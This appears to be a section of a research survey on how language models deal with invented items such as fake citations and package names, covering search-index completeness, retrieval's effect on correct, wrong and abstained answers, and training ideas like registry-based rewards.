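A model cannot go through its training text to check whether a title ever appeared there. A search program can go through an index and report that it found nothing. How much that report is worth depends on how complete the index is. The earlier formula for silence in training text applies here too, with the share of real items that the index lacks as the chance of finding no trace of a real item. If the index contains no false items, the formula gives these results for two starting probabilities, chosen only for illustration:

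| Share of real items in the index | Chance that an unfound item exists, starting at 50% | Starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 98% | 2% | 66% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |

Unicode's list of emoji and the PyPI and npm registries belong in the first row. If a program checks the current version of the right list and the name is missing, the emoji or package doesn't exist. But finding a package's name in a registry proves only that the package exists, not that it is safe or the right one.

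Databases of articles and court decisions are nearly complete but still lack some real items, so the meaning of a failed search depends heavily on how likely the reference was to be false in the first place. If a chatbot gives a reference from memory and half of its references are false, a failed search is strong evidence against it. In a published paper, where almost all references are real, most of the titles that a search can't find will also be real. This is probably why most of the references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged in conference papers turned out to be valid. A tool good enough to check a chatbot's suggestions could still lead to false accusations against many honest authors.

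Concepts and events have no such list. Anyone can coin a term, and people may describe the same train crash in many different words. An ordinary search engine also tends to return pages about something similar when it has no exact match, so the model must work out that a page about a different crash doesn't confirm the one in the question.

### Answers with and without retrieved documents

Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because the search returns no matches, but they did not measure how often. They also explain why search is not a full solution. A rare term may have a few matches, and the model may still describe the term wrongly because it learned so little about it. Searches in languages other than English may miss real things and cause needless refusals. Some hospitals and security agencies can't let a model send queries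 to the web.

Wei and colleagues did measure the effect of retrieved documents, though on questions about real things. These are averages over four tests:

| Model | Without documents: correct / wrong | With documents: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *TruthRL* | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 22.7% / 61.4% | 38.6% / 46.5% |
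| Qwen2.5 7B, *TruthRL* | 18.6% / 12.9% | 37.6% / 14.6% |

Documents increased the share of correct answers for all four models, but they substantially reduced wrong answers only for the original Qwen. The original Llama declined 14.8% of the questions without documents and 8.2% with them, so the documents seem to have made it more likely to answer, whether or not they contained the answer. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama's wrong answers rose from 64.7% to 73.0%. Training it to abstain reduced its errors far more than giving it documents did.

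An invented item is a harder case than any in these tests, because no document can contain the answer. The model has to treat a failed search as a finding and report it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that the usual right-or-wrong reward cannot teach a search agent to do this. Its method gives the agent a larger reward for declining a question it is unlikely to answer correctly, and reduces that reward if the agent starts to decline too often.

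Search can also return results for an item that doesn't exist, if people have already written about it. Alansari and Luqman note that retrieval-based methods for detecting hallucinations are extremely sensitive to the quality of the outside source. A program that only counted mentions would accept the invented package `react-codeshift` and the nonexistent articles listed on Google Scholar. It would do better to look for the package's page in the registry or the article on the journal's website.

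Some mentions of a nonexistent thing make clear that it doesn't exist. A search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* should lead to reports that ChatGPT invented the case, and a search for the seahorse emoji now finds pages saying there isn't one.

### Where a list of denials could work

There are far too many possible article titles for developers to write the missing statements themselves. A list of 1,000 suitable words gives 10²⁴ strings of eight words. Even if only one in a billion made a plausible title, a 20-token denial of each would take 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens, nearly 9,000 times as many as in the corpus that Jung and Gonen searched. One denial of each might not be enough either, because models learned poorly from documents with warnings attached.

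Denials are more practical where the false names are few and models repeat them, as with the seahorse emoji and the 104 package names that all five of Churilov's models invented. They also suit programming libraries, because a program could use a library's naming rules to generate likely false names, such as `receive_message_batch`, and check them against the real list of functions. But a denial such as "There is no such package" becomes false as soon as somebody registers the name.

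With a complete list, nobody needs to write a separate denial for each missing item. A list of the emoji in Unicode 18.0, together with a statement that it is complete, rules out the seahorse, the swordfish and everything else not on it. A program can reliably check whether an item is on the list by looking for an exact match, but a model that has only read the list in training may not be able to do so reliably.

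A registry could also supply labelled errors automatically. During post-training, a program could check every package name a model writes against the registry and give a low reward for each one that doesn't exist. The model would produce the false names itself, so developers would not have to guess which ones to deny. Developers could then test the model on invented packages that never came up in training and on equally obscure real ones. If it rejected only the invented ones, it would have learned something about which packages exist, but if it became more doubtful about both, it would have learned only to be more cautious.
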